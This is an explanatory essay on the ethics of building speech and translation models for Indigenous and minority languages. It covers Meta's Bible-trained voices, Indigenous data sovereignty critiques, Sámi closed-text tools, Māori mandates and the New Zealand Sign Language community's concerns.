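The speech models that Meta trained on New Testament recordings can recognise and produce speech in more than 1,100 languages. Developers can combine them with a text translator to translate speech, though the models themselves do not translate. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues, 2023) reports that the recordings came from Faith Comes By Hearing, a provider of audio Bibles, and two other sources. Nearly every recording has a single reader, and Meta used one recording per dialect or script to train each artificial voice, so people in a small community might recognise the reader.

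The First Peoples' Cultural Council, the Endangered Languages Project and Pine criticise Meta in a paper they last revised in June 2026. Their charges concern artificial voices for four Indigenous languages of Canada:

- Meta scraped the recordings, apparently against the provider's terms of use.
- It released the models without the knowledge or permission of the people who had made the recordings.
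- It consulted no Indigenous communities or speakers before building and releasing the models.

They add that the open licences large companies often use compound the harm by letting anyone build on data the companies took without proper consent. In their view, AI developers frequently violate OCAP in such ways.

The Council and Pine describe the breach of terms only as "apparent". Meta's own account supports the charge about consultation, since Pratap and colleagues' discussion of ethics mentions talking to Christian ethicists but not to any Indigenous community. To evaluate the artificial voices in all the languages, they had speech recognisers transcribe the output. For 125 of 144 North American languages, the transcripts had at most five errors per 100 characters. This is evidence that the voices are intelligible, but it can't show whether a community finds them acceptable.

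Meta gave its reasons in 2023, so they are not a reply to the Council. Pratap and colleagues wanted to give more people access to information and help preserve the world's languages. They noted that many languages may disappear this century and that the narrow coverage of current technology may contribute. They also argued that most Christians would not object to this use of the New Testament, that the models showed little religious bias, and that researchers had long used the same kind of text. One earlier project had built voices for 699 languages from similar sources.

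The argument about access is the strongest. If Meta had negotiated with every community, it would almost certainly have covered far fewer languages. The other arguments don't address the Council's complaint. Christian ethicists can judge whether believers would mind, but they can't consent on behalf of the person whose voice Meta used. The earlier research shows that the practice is common, and Hutchinson criticises it for treating religious texts as "just data" and overlooking their colonial histories.

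An open licence would not settle the dispute either. *OpenBibleTTS* (2026), a newer set of scripture-based speech models, uses only collections that were checked for a Creative Commons licence allowing reuse. That deals with copyright and terms of use, but someone who agreed to a free recording of the Gospels may never have imagined that a computer would use their voice to say other things.

*Developing multilingual speech synthesis system for Ojibwe, Mi'kmaq, and Maliseet* (2025) describes a smaller project that took a different approach, working with the communities and paying the people who provided voices and rated the results. Its developers still warn that others could use the technology for impersonation, which they consider especially dangerous for communities with little experience of such technology. Consent lets people weigh that danger before they lend their voices, but doesn't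 remove it. However, the project covered three languages, compared with more than a thousand in Meta's.

### What the Council asks for

The Council and Pine want companies to leave ownership of all data and models with their community partners. They say companies should renew consent throughout a project, including before release, and should not publish a model openly unless a community language authority has clearly agreed.

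A translation system for one language could meet these terms, but a model such as Meta's Omnilingual MT could not. Its languages share most of their parameters, so no single community can own its part of the model. If a community withdrew consent after an open release, Meta could not recall the copies people had already downloaded. Under the Council's terms, developers would have to leave out every language whose community had not agreed, or build separate systems, which would benefit less from data in related larger languages.

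Communities should publish terms of use for their language data and protect it against scraping, or restrict public access to some of it. The First Peoples' Cultural Council's *Check Before You Tech* (2020) is a checklist for communities considering buying or building language software. It covers control of the data, the long-term cost of maintenance, and how learners and speakers will use the product. The 2026 paper also has ten questions for technology companies, including who takes part in judging the risks and what the company will do if a community objects to a released model. Even a community that wants a translator could use these questions to find out whether the company plans to maintain it.

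### Closed texts and free tools for Sámi

Wiechetek and colleagues describe a compromise in which the texts stay closed but the tools are free. They build spelling checkers, translators and other software for the Sámi languages of northern Europe at the communities' request. Their university in Tromsø and the Norwegian Sámi Parliament have been collecting Sámi text since at least 2006. The public part of the collection is mostly official documents, and the closed part contains copyrighted work.

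Most writers were willing to contribute because the developers promised to use the texts only to build tools, never publish them in full, and make the tools publicly available. These terms let writers keep control of their books while giving speakers free software. The newspaper Ávvir donated all its volumes from 1996 onwards.

The arrangement suits the group's methods because linguists write many of the grammatical rules by hand, which takes far less text than training a large model. The protection would be weaker if developers trained a neural translation model on the closed texts and gave it away, because the model could reproduce passages from them, as the New Testament models reproduced verses.

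Wiechetek and colleagues also want language experts from the community to check the output. They tested a neural translator from Tartu, Estonia, on an English news article about a protest in Oslo against wind farms in a Sámi reindeer-herding area. The article was about the Norwegian government violating human rights, but in the South Sámi translation the government appeared to accuse others of doing so. South Sámi has about 500 speakers, and many of its writers learned it at school from only a few hours of lessons a week, so not every reader would be sure that the translation was at fault.

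Other communities may find the arrangement hard to copy. Sámi political leaders have authorised the developers, and the Sámi have elected parliaments that can speak for them. Many communities that speak small languages have no such institution.

### Open release, community control or no system

Open release of language data and translation tools most helps people who have no influence with a language authority. A student can build a dictionary app without asking permission, and a family that has moved abroad can use a translator without proving that it belongs to the community. The case for open release is strongest for material that is already public and contains nothing private, such as translated government notices.

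The main argument against releasing language data openly is that nobody can reverse it. A community that keeps control of its data can still publish it later, which favours keeping control while people are undecided. The argument is weaker when waiting does harm, as it does during a disaster or when the last fluent speakers are elderly.

Community control also has drawbacks. Someone has to answer requests, maintain servers and pay for both, and most communities have fewer engineers than Te Hiku Media. Control can also give a few people power over how everyone else uses the language.

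Having no machine translation system protects ceremonies and private meetings best, provided that outsiders respect the decision. An advice column by the Endangered Languages Project quotes Danielle Boyer, the Anishinaabe roboticist who built a robot for teaching her language, on the use of AI with Indigenous languages: "if it can't be done right it shouldn't be done at all". She also says that people may use it with great care, so she is demanding quality rather than rejecting AI altogether. A complete refusal would disadvantage some people much more than others. An elder who speaks only the Indigenous language can't read a hospital leaflet in the majority language, while the community leaders who negotiate with companies usually can. One of Mager and colleagues' participants named communication with monolingual people as an advantage of machine translation.

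For many communities, the most sensible choice is probably to keep control of sensitive recordings but let every speaker use the tools. The rules could also depend on the audience, as with the advice to offer different Guarani translators to community members and the general public. A community should still be able to refuse machine translation altogether, since its members would live with the consequences.

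### Who speaks for a community?

Millions of people in several countries speak Quechua, and no council represents them all. Mager and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to work out whom to ask for permission when a people has no central authority. The Endangered Languages Project advises developers to establish who can approve a project and who can later change or withdraw permission, and warns that people in a community rarely agree on everything. One of the Council's ten questions is how a company checks that the speakers it works with have a mandate. Without such a check, a company could work with any speakers who agree to the project, whether or not they represent others.

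Te Hiku Media got its mandate from a May 2013 meeting at a marae, a Māori communal meeting place, where elders and other native speakers passed two resolutions that led to its digital work. But 84% of the iwi (tribal) members live outside the region, according to *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*, so a local meeting could not easily include most of them. Te Hiku Media also answers to five iwi, and other Māori groups may make different decisions about their own recordings.

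If nobody can speak for the whole language, a developer can at least let different people decide about different material. People could decide about recordings of their own voices, ceremonial leaders about sacred songs, and an assembly about its minutes. Mager and colleagues mention a set of labels that communities can use to show what they permit. These permissions don't settle whether to release the translator, because one trained entirely on freely given everyday sentences might still be able to translate a sacred song. The people who keep such songs should therefore have a say before the release, even if they contributed nothing to the training text.

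The debate over New Zealand Sign Language (NZSL) raises the same problem for a community without a territory of its own. About 25,000 people in New Zealand use NZSL, not all of them Deaf. *Tāngata Turi raise alarms over AI risks to New Zealand Sign Language* (Dalton-Reedy, 2026) reports that the NZSL Board and Māori Deaf leaders called in October 2026 for Deaf people to lead the development of AI for NZSL. They base this claim on Deaf people's experience as well as their use of the language. Schools once discouraged Deaf children from signing, and Deaf education did not accept NZSL until 1993.

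Rāhera Turner, who chairs a Māori Deaf advisory group, said that AI-generated signing she had seen looked unnatural, and objected to people making up signs. Catherine Greenwood, who chairs the Board, worried about mistakes in hospitals and courts, and about the income of Deaf people who teach the language. Neither wants to ban the technology. The Board accepts that AI could improve access to information and services, but wants human expertise to remain central in health care and justice.

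The Board also says that being publicly visible does not mean a person has consented to having their language, image or movement used to train AI. Leaving a name off a written sentence can hide who wrote it, but a video of someone signing usually shows their face, and hiding the face would remove part of the language because facial expressions carry grammar in sign languages. Even if Deaf leaders approve a project, its developers would still need the consent of each person in the videos.
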